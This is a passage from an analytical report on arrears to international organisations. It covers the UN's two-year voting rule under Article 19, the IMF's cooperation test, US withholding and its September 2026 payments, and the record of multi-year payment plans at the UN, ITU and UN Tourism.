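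A change in a member's payment habits is probably better evidence of whether it cannot or will not pay than the habits themselves. If Chayes and Chayes are right that governments pay out of routine, a member that stops after years of paying every February has either suffered some disruption or made a decision. A debt crisis or a coup in the same year would support a plea of inability. ISHR finds that the payment records of Japan, China and Türkiye have all worsened sharply since 2019, and lack of money is hardly a credible reason in Japan's case.

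Payments to other creditors help show whether a government has money it prefers to spend elsewhere. In October 2016, Zimbabwe used its special drawing rights (SDRs), the reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) issues, to clear its debt to an IMF lending fund, according to the IMF's *Review of the Fund's Strategy on Overdue Financial Obligations* (2018). It was still far behind on its payments to the World Bank and the African Development Bank. Argentina and Pakistan, both large borrowers from the IMF, never finish paying their UN dues within the year, yet no country has newly fallen into long arrears to the IMF since 2001. Their governments can evidently find foreign currency for a creditor that matters enough to them. This does not mean they are rich, because a poor government that can pay only some of its creditors will naturally start with the one that may lend to it again.

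Foreign currency reserves measure a member's ability to pay more directly. Oeking and Sumlinski (2016), in *Arrears to the IMF*, found that previous arrears, low reserves relative to needs and weak institutions were among the main predictors of falling behind. Political trouble, including civil unrest, also made arrears more likely and longer. Batsuuri, Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *What Explains Timely Repayments to the IMF?*, confirmed that reserves, external debt, economic conditions and institutional strength distinguished past cases of timely repayment from long arrears, but found that the link between these factors and repayment has weakened since the 1990s. A committee that relied on the old relationship would now predict too many defaults and might accept too many claims of inability to pay.

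Debts to the IMF are also far larger than dues. The invented country of 20 million people, for example, owes the UN about $890,000 a year. If its government spends 15 per cent of national income, the dues take about 0.01 per cent of its budget. Hardly any government lacks such a sum. One that says it cannot pay usually has to mean that it has no foreign currency to spare, that its parliament has not passed a budget, or that the ministry responsible has stopped working. Reserves are good evidence on the first claim but irrelevant to the other two. Public spending can count against a plea, for example if a government claims to have no dollars in the year that it opens several new embassies.

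Members will adapt to whatever evidence the organisation uses. A government can easily delay a payment to look poor, but it is less likely to run down its reserves for that purpose, because its lenders also watch them.

### The IMF's test of cooperation

The IMF now considers more than a member's payments when it deals with overdue debts. In 1985 it barred every country with overdue debts from its ordinary new loans, whatever the reason for the delay. *Payments Arrears to the Fund*, a chapter of the IMF's history, describes a gradual shift from that rule to case-by-case treatment that encouraged cooperation. The staff and the Executive Board, which represents the member governments, wanted countries to repay on time but worried about moral hazard, because other borrowers might fall behind on purpose if doing so brought better treatment.

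According to the IMF summary of the Board's April 1992 meeting, the Board judges a member by the economic policies it has carried out and its record of payments, and fits the response to the member's circumstances. The Board can formally declare a member uncooperative, and it applies the same two criteria when it decides whether to lift the declaration. It declined to set a timetable in advance for lifting one, so a government cannot just wait for the declaration to lapse.

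Sudan shows how the test can protect a member with very large debts. The IMF (1998) reported that its Board twice considered recommending Sudan's expulsion in 1997/98, but decided against it because Sudan had carried out its economic programme and kept to its payment schedule. Between 2012 and 2017 Sudan paid more than the new charges that fell due, although it had lost much of its oil revenue when South Sudan seceded in 2011. In June 2017 it still owed SDR 967 million.

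Somalia paid nothing over the same five years, but the IMF credited it with trying to cooperate more closely because it had resumed relations in 2013, accepted regular reviews of its economy and then entered two successive one-year programmes monitored by IMF staff. A test based on payment would have classed Somalia with the most determined refusers.

Requiring reforms screens members much as charging interest does. A government that wants to repair its finances benefits from the reforms anyway, but one that is only stalling would suffer politically for little benefit, so it is less likely to carry them out. This test is slow, so it helps little in the first weeks after a missed payment. Greece combined four payments due in June 2015 into one, missed it on 30 June, missed another payment on 13 July and then settled everything on 20 July. Euro-area leaders were discussing its finances at the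 time, and on 1 July an outsider could not have told whether Greece had run out of money or was withholding it to strengthen its bargaining position.

There is some evidence that the approach works. Batsuuri and colleagues found that stronger economies and institutions explain only part of the improvement in repayment since the 1990s, and that the timing of the rest fits the introduction of the cooperative strategy and related policies. This evidence is suggestive at best, because other things also changed in those years and the study is an IMF working paper.

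Another regime could copy only part of this. An inspectorate has neither the economists nor the authority to review a member's budget, and it cannot offer a loan as a reward for reform. It could check whether the member files its reports, admits inspectors, answers letters about the debt and regularly pays something, however small. Zimbabwe paid the IMF $150,000 a month from 2013 until it settled in 2016. These signs are easier to fake than economic reform, especially for a rich government that likes the inspections but doesn't want to pay the bill. They are more convincing from a poor member, for which even small payments and a few trained officials are a real expense.

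### When the money exists but cannot move

Iran was a harder case. It lost its vote in the General Assembly over unpaid dues in both 2021 and 2022, and both times it blamed American sanctions, which made banks unwilling to handle its payments. In January 2022, with American consent, South Korea paid the UN about $18 million from Iranian funds frozen in Korean banks, and Iran recovered its vote.

Most of the usual evidence would have been misleading. Iran appeared able to pay because it owned far more money abroad than it owed the UN. Deferral would not have helped unless the sanctions were about to change. Payment dates are also a poor guide, since ISHR lists Iran among the members that often have not paid by the end of the year, together with Brazil and Israel, which face no comparable obstacle. And Iran would have had reason to blame the sanctions even if it had preferred to keep the money.

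An organisation can verify a blocked payment more easily than poverty, however, by asking the member to order the payment through a named bank and produce the bank's refusal, or to sign over part of a frozen account. An honest member loses nothing by agreeing, because it meant to pay anyway, while one using the sanctions as an excuse would have to give up money it hoped to keep. Iran gave this kind of evidence when it consented to the Korean transfer, at least for the sum involved.

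The Assembly would still have to decide whether sanctions are a condition beyond the member's control. The government that imposes them will say the member could end them by changing its policy, and the member will say they are unlawful. Inspecting accounts cannot settle this disagreement. A regime could avoid the question by requiring any member that imposes sanctions to exempt payments of dues, and by naming a bank in advance that will accept those payments.

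## Penalties for not paying, and what they achieve

Charging interest on deferred dues separates rich members from cash-short ones only if members are penalised for ignoring their bills. Without a penalty, both the rich state and the cash-short state in the example, which each owed 10, could have ignored their bills, and the organisation would have learned nothing from offering to defer their dues.

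A large enough penalty for refusing to pay changes the result. If each of the two states picks its cheapest option, they choose as follows.

| Cost of the penalty to each state | Rich state (10.2 to pay now) | Cash-short state (11.55 to defer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 11 | Pays now | Refuses |
| 13 | Pays now | Defers |

If the penalty is set at 11, it falls only on the state that needed more time. The same penalty may also hurt one state much more than another. If the harm is 3 for the rich state and 13 for the poor one, the poor state arranges to pay and the rich one keeps its money. Many governments pay out of habit or respect for the law, so the penalty only has to change what the others do. At the UN, the penalty is the loss of a vote.

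### The two-year rule

To apply the two-year limit in Article 19, UN staff add up a member's unpaid assessments for the regular budget, peacekeeping and the international criminal tribunals, then compare the sum with the member's total assessments for the previous two calendar years. A bill counts as unpaid only from 1 January of the following year, so a member that pays every December never reaches the limit.

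A member whose debt reaches the threshold loses its General Assembly vote unless the Assembly grants an exemption. It keeps its seat and may still speak, and it regains the vote once it has paid enough to bring the debt below the threshold.

A state that owes 10 a year and starts with no debt can exploit this rule.

| Year | Bill | Payment | Debt on the next 1 January | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
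| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 19.9 | 20 |
| Every later year | 10 | 10 | 19.9 | 20 |

After ten years the state has paid 80.1 of the 100 it owed in dues and has never lost its vote. The UN charges no interest on late dues, so the state can leave the remaining 19.9 unpaid indefinitely at no extra cost.

The rule still has some force, because from the third year the state must pay as much as a member with no debt. *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, in Eugene Chen's newsletter casquebleu (2025), makes this point about the United States, which would have to pay roughly a full year's assessment every year once it reached the limit. A state that keeps paying only part of its bill will eventually reach the limit. If it pays 17 per cent of an annual assessment of 10, its debt grows to 8.3, then 16.6, then 24.9, and it loses its vote after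 three years. *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the same three years for the United States if it cut its budget for international organisations by 83 per cent.

The threshold also falls when budgets shrink. If the annual bill drops from 10 to 8.5, the threshold is 17 after two years, and the state that owes 19.9 must pay off some of its old debt to keep its vote.

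Article 19 gives a member that is far behind much less reason to pay. A state that owes 80 must pay more than 60 before it can vote again, so a payment of 30 does not restore its vote. Venezuela is in roughly this position. It owed about $134 million in September 2025. To recover its vote, it would have to pay at least $115.7 million, according to Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026). A UN spokesperson told the agency that partial payments can preserve a member's vote, but only those that bring the debt below the threshold do so.

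### The crisis of 1964 and 1965

The UN sent a force to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956 and another to the Congo in 1960, and the General Assembly charged all members for both. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. Neither claimed to be short of money. The Soviet government held that only the Security Council, where it had a veto, could set up such forces and decide who paid for them. France denied that the Assembly could oblige members to pay for such operations.

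The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which the Charter requires members to share. In July 1962 the Court advised, by nine votes to five, that they were (*Certain Expenses of the United Nations*). The Court reasoned that the Charter does not limit the UN's expenses to administration, and that it gives the Security Council "primary", not exclusive, responsibility for peace. The Charter reserves enforcement action against a state for the Council, but the Court did not regard either force as such action. The Assembly accepted the opinion that December, but France and the Soviet Union still did not pay.

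When the Assembly met on 1 December 1964, the Soviet debt had already passed the two-year threshold, and France's was due to pass it a month later. The United States argued that the Soviet Union had automatically lost its vote. Soviet officials warned that they might leave the UN if the Assembly enforced the rule. The members avoided the question by not voting for almost the whole session. They adopted only decisions that nobody objected to, and they filled empty Security Council seats through private consultations.

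The United States gave way in August 1965. Its ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, accepted that the Assembly would not enforce Article 19 in this case, but said that if other members could make exceptions to their duty to pay, his government reserved the same right. Members then agreed not to apply Article 19 to the debts for these two forces and to seek voluntary contributions instead.

The Court's opinion had settled the law, as far as an advisory opinion can, but it had not made either government more willing to pay. Most members preferred to leave the bill unpaid rather than risk a superpower leaving, and they went without normal voting for an entire session to avoid that risk. This is strong evidence that a penalty can fail against a powerful state that denies it owes the money, but weaker evidence about a state that accepts the debt and puts off paying.

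### Who owes the money in 2026

The Assembly has since applied Article 19 mostly to small debtors, while two large debtors have come to owe most of the money. ANI's *Consistently paid its UN assessments in full, on time* (2026) reports the totals that India's delegate gave the Assembly's budget committee in October. The US figures in the table come from the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions* (2025) and Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

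| | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid regular-budget dues | $1.87 billion | $1.46 billion |
| United States' part | $1.5 billion | $1.31 billion |
| Unpaid peacekeeping dues | $3.7 billion | $4.1 billion |
| United States' part | $2.36 billion | $2.95 billion |
| Members that had paid the regular budget in full | 136 | 141 |

India's delegate said that one state owed more than 90 per cent of the regular-budget debt and that two owed about 88 per cent of the peacekeeping debt. The United States owes 72 per cent of the peacekeeping debt. The other state is presumably China, which would then owe about $660 million. Some of China's debt is probably recent, because the peacekeeping year begins in July.

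Unpaid regular-budget dues at the end of 2025 were nearly 45 per cent of that year's assessments, up from about 15 per cent a decade earlier, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026). Yet other members have, if anything, become more punctual. In May 2026 the United Nations (2026) reported that 106 members had already paid in full, the most at that time of year in two decades. Putting more pressure on small debtors would bring in very little money, because the 51 members with the smallest regular-budget debts together owed $37 million in September 2025, about 2 per cent of the total.

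### Why the United States withholds

The United States has withheld UN dues since 1980, for several reasons. It routinely pays some dues about a year late, a practice the Congressional Research Service traces to withholding under President Reagan. The legal cap on US peacekeeping payments has added more than $1 billion to its debt to the UN.

Most of the rest is conditional. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) describes a 2026 law that withholds 10 per cent of the funds for certain UN bodies until the Secretary of State reports progress on matters such as audits, whistleblower protection and what the law calls anti-Israel bias. In April the administration reportedly told other members that it would pay a "significant" part of its debt if the UN changed its pension system and cut more senior posts. Other members reject such bargaining.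 According to the United Nations, China's delegate told the budget committee in May that payments "must not be made with strings attached".

The administration also chooses which peacekeeping missions to pay for. It can do this because members receive a separate bill for almost every mission, according to casquebleu. In August, the State Department told Congress that it planned to pay $125 million for peacekeeping, earmarked for operations in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to Associated Press' *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). Article 19 doesn't discourage this, because a dollar for a favoured mission reduces the total debt as much as a dollar for any other.

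### The payments of September 2026

The United States paid the UN $160 million in February 2026, $102 million for peacekeeping on 11 September and $725 million for the regular budget on 15 September. A UN spokesman said afterwards that the country was "no longer in jeopardy" of losing its vote in 2027, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026).

A rough calculation suggests that on 1 January 2027 the United States will still be close to the threshold for losing its vote. Its regular-budget bills were $827 million for 2025 and $767 million for 2026, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Its 26.15 per cent share of two recent peacekeeping budgets, of $5.4 billion and $5.1 billion, comes to about $2.75 billion. Adding these amounts gives a threshold of about $4.3 billion, and the United States owed $4.26 billion on 30 September. Before its September payments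 it owed about $5.1 billion, so it needed to pay roughly $750 million to keep its vote, and it paid $827 million.

This estimate could easily be wrong by $100 million, because peacekeeping budget years do not match calendar years and the estimate leaves out the tribunals. But it is consistent with casquebleu's October 2025 forecast that the United States would have to pay around $1 billion to stay below the threshold. The United States had paid $987 million in 2026 by the end of September.

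The United States therefore looks very much like the state that owes 19.9. Officials may have chosen the amount to protect the country's vote, but UN reform and the availability of money could also explain the payment. An American official said in August that any payment would depend on continued reform, and the UN had by then cut its regular budget by 15 per cent and its staff by 19 per cent. Congress had also approved $3.1 billion in February for dues to the UN and other international organisations. The amount fits the first explanation well, but a single payment cannot rule out the other two.

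The United States could next lose its vote on 1 January 2028. If budgets stay about the same, it will have to pay roughly $2.1 billion in 2027 to keep its vote, more than twice what it had paid in 2026 by the end of September. casquebleu expected it to reach the threshold for losing its vote in either 2027 or 2028. The September payments prevented this in 2027, but paying double would be a large change for an administration that requested nothing for the regular budget or peacekeeping in its 2026 budget.

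### Penalties in other organisations

Other organisations set different deadlines or take away something other than the vote.

| Organisation | When the penalty applies | What the member loses |
|---|---|---|
| International Maritime Organization | A bill is still unpaid a year after it fell due | Its vote in the assembly, council and committees |
| World Health Organization | The member assembly decides to act on unpaid dues | Its vote and, if the assembly chooses, services |
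| World Trade Organization | Arrears pass one year, with stricter measures later | The right to chair WTO bodies, then most training and technical help |
| African Union | In stages, from six months to two years | The right to speak, then posts, then participation in meetings |
| International Monetary Fund | In stages, while loan repayments are overdue | New loans, then its vote, and finally membership |

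The one-year rule for shipping stops a member from permanently owing almost two years' dues while keeping its vote. A state whose dues are 10 a year must pay each bill within a year, so it can never owe much more than 10 without losing its vote.

Losing services can be a stronger threat than losing a vote, but mainly for members that use the services. Poor states would suffer most because they rely most on training and technical help, and some of them fell behind on payments because they had no money. Some services are also too useful to other members to withdraw. A debtor's neighbours would be in danger if an inspectorate stopped inspecting the debtor's laboratories or a health agency stopped helping during an epidemic. Such bodies can more safely withhold benefits that only the debtor receives, such as fellowships or early access to research.

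Barring a debtor from chairing committees is better aimed at governments that can pay, because rich states also want to run meetings and place their nationals in senior posts. It costs the organisation almost nothing and does not harm the debtor's population. But it is unlikely to persuade any government to pay hundreds of millions of dollars.

Expulsion is the most severe penalty, but it may be the least useful against a member that is withholding payment. An expelled member owes no new contributions, its old debt is harder to collect, and it is no longer subject to the regime's inspections or rules. In January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities. Threatening to expel the United States from one of those bodies would have meant threatening it with an outcome it had already chosen. The UN Charter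 allows the General Assembly to expel a member that persistently violates the Charter, but only on the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto.

### Whether penalties bring in money

The effect of Article 19 is hard to measure because every UN member is subject to it. Nobody can observe how they would have behaved without it. The best evidence comes from members that have lost their votes or come close to losing them.

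Some governments paid soon after losing their votes. Guinea and Vanuatu, which each needed to pay less than $75,000, recovered their votes in early 2022, at about the same time as Iran. Such quick payment suggests that these governments wanted their votes back, and that at least Guinea and Vanuatu could have found the money earlier.

The United States came close to losing its vote in the UN General Assembly in the late 1990s. Congress then passed the Helms-Biden agreement, a law that tied payment of the country's debt to UN reforms. The ceiling on any member's share of the UN regular budget was then cut to 22 per cent, which saves the United States about $95 million a year at 2026 rates. The threat to its vote may have led the United States to negotiate, but it was also offered a permanent discount, which gives it some reason to let its debts grow again.

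The clearest failure was at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. The United States stopped paying in 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine, because American law forbade funding any UN body that did so. It lost its vote in 2013 but still did not pay, and at the end of 2018 it left, owing more than $600 million. After Congress relaxed the law, the United States returned in 2023 and began to pay off the debt. Officials argued that its absence had helped China gain influence. In July 2025 the government decided to leave again. Losing the vote may have contributed a little to the decision to pay, as part of the lost influence, but payments resumed only ten years later, after policy changed in Washington.

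Lending institutions have a somewhat better record of getting members to pay. Sudan lost its vote at the IMF in 1993 and regained it in 2000, after resuming payments. But the IMF could also offer normal relations with lenders and, eventually, debt relief, so we can tell little from Sudan's case about how much losing the vote mattered on its own.

A more systematic test would look at how members' debts are distributed around the two-year threshold. If governments manage their payments to protect their votes, many more debts should lie just below the threshold than just above it. The UN records every member's bills and payments, so the data for this test exist. Even a clear cluster below the threshold would show only that Article 19 limits how much members owe, not that it makes them pay on time.

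### Why the vote matters more to small states

Every member has one vote in the General Assembly, but keeping it costs some members far more than others. A state such as Burundi, with the minimum regular assessment and a 90 per cent discount on peacekeeping, owes the UN about $37,000 a year. The United States owes about $2.1 billion, about 57,000 times as much. Even if the two governments valued their votes equally, the threat of losing them would be far more likely to make Burundi pay.

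Member states probably do not value their General Assembly votes equally. For a small state, the vote is one of the few things it has that larger governments want. It may now also help the state get American aid, because Congress has told the Secretary of State to tie consideration of bilateral aid to whether countries' UN votes align with American interests. The United States, by contrast, can influence other governments through trade, aid and military alliances. If it lost its Assembly vote, it would keep its vote and veto in the Security Council, where the UN makes most of its binding decisions on peace and security.

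Losing the Assembly vote would still do the United States some harm. Some members of Congress argue that withholding payment already weakens its case for reform and lets China and Russia gain influence. The Assembly also votes on the UN's budget, which is the subject of many American demands. These concerns may keep the country's debt near the two-year threshold, but they have not made it pay off the debt.

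Members also find it easier to punish a small state, because they would hardly miss its dues if it left in protest. In 1964 the argument over whether Article 19 applied automatically gave members a way to avoid confronting the Soviet Union. A regime can reduce this problem if its rules start the penalty on a fixed date unless members vote to lift it. No government then has to propose punishing the regime's largest contributor, and any government that wants to protect the debtor must do so openly.

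## Deferred settlement and payment plans

A member deep in debt may be willing to start paying but unable to raise enough at once to regain its vote. Deferral lets it pay later, usually in instalments under a payment plan. The debt remains, but the organisation receives something each year and the member has a target it can reach.

### How a plan runs

The UN's system of multi-year payment plans dates from 2002, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 57/4 B. According to the United Nations' *Multi-year payment plans* (2020), a member draws up a schedule, with advice from UN staff if it wants, and submits it to the Secretary-General to inform the other members. Each year the member should pay part of its arrears as well as that year's dues, so that new debt does not replace the old, and it should clear the arrears within six years where possible. The Secretary-General reports annually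 on what each member promised and what it had paid by 31 December.

Payment plans are voluntary because the Committee on Contributions recognised that some members might be too poor to offer one. A plan does not automatically restore a member's vote, but when a member requests an exemption under Article 19, the Committee and the Assembly consider its plan and its record of following the plan as one factor. The Committee's notice for its June 2026 meeting, *Next session*, lists both payment plans and exemption requests on the agenda.

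If a member misses an instalment, the shortfall appears in the next annual report and may count against the member's next request for an exemption. The Organisation of African Unity, the forerunner of the African Union, once linked repayment to relief more directly. Its Council of Ministers' *Decision on the Report of the Secretary General* temporarily exempted Somalia from sanctions on condition that it submitted a repayment schedule and started paying.

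An organisation's accounts should separate overdue contributions from those a member has permission to pay later. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), for example, lists instalments due in future years separately from arrears.

### A schedule with one missed year

Suppose a member has dues of 1 a year, owes 6 and agrees to clear the debt in six years. Without interest, it pays 2 a year. If the organisation charges 6 per cent a year on the unpaid part of the old debt, the member pays an extra 0.36 in the first year, falling to 0.06 in the sixth. The last two columns show what happens, without interest, if the member pays nothing in year 3 and then resumes paying 2 a year.

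| Year | Payment, no interest | Debt left | Payment, 6% interest | Payment, year 3 missed | Debt left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.36 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.30 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.24 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.18 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2.06 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

One missed year adds two years to the plan, because the member skips an instalment and its unpaid dues are added to its debt. To finish on time, it would have to pay about 2.67 in each of the last three years, a third more than it paid before. Missing year 3 also raises total interest from 1.26 over six years to about 1.87 over eight, if the unpaid interest is added to the debt.

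If this member belonged to the UN, it would lose its vote once its arrears reached 2, the total of its contributions due for the previous two years. Even if it made every payment in the plan on time, it would need an exemption to vote before its fifth payment.

### The UN's eight plans

Eight states have submitted multi-year payment plans to the UN, and seven have completed them. The United Nations' *Échéanciers de paiement pluriannuels* (2004), an early annual report on these plans, gives the schedules of five of the states.

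| Member | Date and length of latest plan | Amount promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 2000, 11 years | $1.42 million | Cleared its arrears in early 2009 |
| Moldova | 2001, 5 years | $3.3 million | Completed the plan in 2005 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | 2002, 8 years | $694,411 | Paid $34,254 |
| Georgia | 2003, 10 years | $7.76 million | Cleared its arrears in early 2007 |
| Niger | 2004, 9 years | $547,000 | Cleared its arrears in early 2007 |

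Of the other three, Iraq paid a lump sum in 2005, the year it submitted its plan, and Liberia cleared its arrears in 2012 under a plan from 2006. In 2020, Somalia needed to pay at least $1.41 million to recover its vote, according to a letter from Secretary-General António Guterres. It submitted a plan in 2023 and paid off its arrears in 2024, ahead of schedule, according to the United Nations' *Planes de pago plurianuales* (2025).

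The completion rate of seven out of eight states overstates how well payment plans work. States volunteer for these plans, and a government that expects to have money is more likely to offer one. The UN also counts only a state's latest schedule. Georgia submitted four schedules, Moldova three, Liberia two and the other five states one each. The eight states completed seven of these 14 schedules.

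Georgia's early record was dreadful. It promised $801,300 for 2001 and paid $302,218, then promised $671,818 for 2002 and paid $70,298. In 2003 it paid $14,759. At the end of that year it still owed $7.1 million, almost as much as four years earlier. It then cleared the whole debt more than six years before the last instalment was due. Tajikistan went the other way and promised too little. By the end of 2003 it had paid $1.1 million, about four times what its schedule required. (The UN counts credits to a member's account as payments in all these figures.)

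São Tomé paid $29,146 in 2002, more than the $27,237 it had promised, but only $929 the next year. Asking for money at signing, which is meant to expose members that do not intend to pay, would therefore not have revealed the problem. The schedule also made the plan easy to accept but very hard to complete, because it left most of the burden to the end. The last instalment was $153,752, more than four times São Tomé's dues for that year.

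The size of São Tomé's debt does not explain why it failed when others succeeded. At the end of 2001 it owed about 38 times its next annual bill, while a year earlier Tajikistan had owed more than 120 times its own. The UN's reports record payments but not the reasons for them, so it is unclear from them how much São Tomé's failure was due to a lack of money or to its priorities.

São Tomé paid roughly $50,000 in each of four years between 2014 and 2018. After the first payment, it indicated that it would revise its payment plan, according to the United Nations' *Multi-year payment plans* (2015). Its debt rose from $598,375 before the plan began to $905,343 at the end of 2019. By 2023 the Committee on Contributions was urging it to submit a new plan.

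Few other debtors have tried the system. In October 2022, the UN's Controller told the General Assembly's budget committee that there had been no new plans in recent years, although several members had said they were considering one. Somalia's plan followed in 2023, but no plan was in force at the end of 2024. The UN Committee on Contributions' *Sessions* records that in June 2025 the Committee again urged debtors to submit "practical" plans.

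The likely reason is that a plan gives a debtor very little. The UN charges no interest, so a state without a plan can pay just as slowly at no extra cost. It can also get an exemption without a plan, as São Tomé has done since its own lapsed. If a state submits a schedule and misses it, the UN publishes the shortfall. The UN was still publishing São Tomé's two decades later.

### Interest and cancelled agreements at the ITU

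The ITU gives its debtors more reason to negotiate. It charges no interest for the first three months of the financial year, then 3 per cent a year for the next three months and 6 per cent after that, according to the ITU's *Arrears and special arrears accounts* (2026). A state that left a bill of 100,000 Swiss francs unpaid all year would owe 3,750 francs in interest.

An ITU member that cannot pay its debt at once can negotiate a repayment agreement, and the ITU then moves the debt to a special account. If the member misses the agreed payments, the ITU cancels the agreement and tells the member to negotiate another. In 2025 the ITU signed agreements with the Democratic Republic of Congo, Gabon, Gambia, Guinea-Bissau and a Sudanese telephone company, and cancelled its agreements with Cameroon and Somalia. It had already cancelled seven others, including Liberia's.

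The sums in live and cancelled agreements suggest that some debts go through this process repeatedly.

| End of year | Live agreements (million francs) | Cancelled agreements (million francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17.2 | 2.1 |
| 2019 | 4.6 | 14.6 |
| 2021 | 6.2 | 13.3 |
| 2022 | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| 2023 | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| 2025 | 9.5 | 12.9 |

The combined total changes little from year to year, but in some years much of it moves from one column to the other. Live agreements peak in 2018 and 2022, when the ITU held its Plenipotentiary Conference, where members elect the union's leaders. Some debtors may have signed agreements to be able to vote and then stopped paying, but two peaks are weak evidence of this.

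Members also may not have to pay the interest. In March 2026 the Secretary-General asked the ITU's governing council to write off 165,739 francs of interest for Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria, Israel and Pakistan. The request listed no unpaid principal for any of them, presumably because they had paid it. Forgiving interest once a member has paid the principal gives late payers a reason to finish paying. But the interest then no longer distinguishes a state that is short of cash from a rich one that expects to be forgiven.

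Companies can also join the ITU, which is much stricter with them than with states. It suspends a company whose payment is six months late and expels it three months later if the company has not agreed on a repayment schedule with the ITU, although the Secretary-General may be flexible. Between 2018 and 2025, the arrears of companies and other non-state members fell from 11.3 million francs to 1.1 million, while those of states rose from 8.7 million to 13.3 million. Some of the fall may reflect write-offs, which the ITU makes when a company has gone into liquidation or cannot be forced to pay.

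### UN Tourism's conditions

UN Tourism offers members in arrears clearer terms. A member that owes two years' dues loses its vote and the agency's services, and one that owes four years' dues faces suspension unless it agrees to a payment plan. A member with a plan can get a temporary exemption from both penalties if it pays the current year's dues before the assembly that reviews its case and keeps strictly to the schedule. UN Tourism's *Suspension of membership in accordance with Article 34 of the Statutes* (2025) reports how ten states had done under these rules by 30 June 2025.

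| Member | Length of plan (years) | Up to date? |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 30 | Yes |
| Laos | 26 | Yes |
| Iraq | 25 | Yes |
| Kyrgyzstan | 21 | Yes |
| Turkmenistan | 10 | Yes |
| Malawi | 20 | No |
| Uganda | 20 | No |
| Gambia | 15 | No |
| Uruguay | 13 | No |
| Venezuela | 10 | No |

Cambodia has made every payment since 2006 and Laos every payment since 2005. Members with longer plans have mostly kept up with their payments better, perhaps because their instalments are smaller. Ten cases are too few to be sure, and some of the longest plans are also the oldest, so their members have had time to get used to paying.

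A long plan can cost the organisation a lot. If the member that owed 6 had 30 years to clear its debt instead of six, its annual payment, including dues, would fall from 2 to 1.2. Without interest, and at a discount rate of 6 per cent, the debt instalments would be worth only about 2.75 today, less than half the debt. The organisation would still recover more than it would from a six-year plan that the member abandoned after one payment.

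UN Tourism is lenient in enforcing "strict observance". The draft resolution for its November 2025 assembly would have let all five members that had fallen behind keep their exemptions, with a warning that the penalties would return if they had not caught up by 1 April 2026. The assembly gave Sierra Leone and Sudan a similar warning in 2023. By June 2025 the penalties applied to Sudan again, while the agency's executive council had endorsed another exemption for Sierra Leone.

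### What repayment records reveal

A government's record with one organisation is a poor guide to whether it will pay another. Somalia completed its UN payment plan in 2024 but lost its ITU agreement for non-payment in 2025. Niger cleared its UN arrears in 2007, yet in June 2025 it owed UN Tourism €761,043 in dues from 32 different years. Iraq paid off the UN and has kept to its 25-year plan with UN Tourism. Governments short of money seem to choose which organisations to pay, so when a member breaks a plan, the committee should ask which organisations it paid instead.

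Somalia's case also shows how quickly inability to pay can end. On 9 October 2024 the UN General Assembly accepted that conditions beyond Somalia's control had stopped it from paying the minimum. Ten weeks later, the United Nations' *Letter dated 18 Dec. 2024 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2024) reported that Somalia had paid enough to fall below the limit. This fits a government that was waiting for money, the kind of member that deferral helps most.

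A member that is short of money every year may be unable to keep up with even the longest realistic payment schedule. If São Tomé had spread its 2019 debt over 30 years without interest, it would have had to pay about $68,000 a year, including current dues. In its better years it paid about $50,000. A plan for such a member mostly leads to missed payments, which make the member look unwilling to pay when it may be too poor.

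Serial rescheduling is harder to judge. At the end of 2003, Georgia and São Tomé had both broken their promises and paid almost nothing that year, and only later events showed the difference between them. A regime that allowed no second plan would have given up on Georgia more than five years before it paid in full. But a regime that allows unlimited new plans lets a member keep its privileges by signing agreements it doesn't intend to honour. A regime could compromise by allowing a new plan but restoring the vote only after the member has paid a full year's dues and one instalment. Georgia could have met that condition when its money arrived.

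### Greece and CERN

Members can also arrange a deferral before they fall behind. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between defunding its own research institutes and failing to pay its fees to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. According to Curl, CERN negotiated a new payment plan that temporarily suspended the fees, so Greece could keep funding its institutes without being expelled.

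The arrangement protected the value of Greece's CERN membership as well as its budget. If a country closes its physics institutes to pay its CERN contributions, it has few physicists left to use CERN's facilities. Similarly, a state that dismissed its laboratory inspectors to pay its dues to an inspectorate would have few people left to make use of its membership.

Curl does not say whether Greece later paid the suspended fees. If it did, CERN in effect gave it a loan. Otherwise, CERN waived part of Greece's dues, and either the other members paid more or CERN had less to spend on its work.

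### Promissory notes

Some treaty funds let donors that are able to pay delay the transfer of cash. The donor deposits a promissory note, a signed promise to pay a fixed sum when the fund asks for it, usually without interest. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects under several treaties, accepts such notes. A project may take years to spend its grant, so the fund can cash the notes gradually, normally on a schedule agreed with the donors.

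Suppose a donor gives a promissory note for 30 and the fund needs 10 at the start of each of the next three years. The fund cashes 10 each time, and no project has to wait. If it had received all 30 in cash at the start, it could have earned interest on the unspent part, which at 4 per cent would be 0.8 in the first year and 0.4 in the second. The delay therefore costs the fund 1.2, and the donor gains about that much by keeping its money longer.

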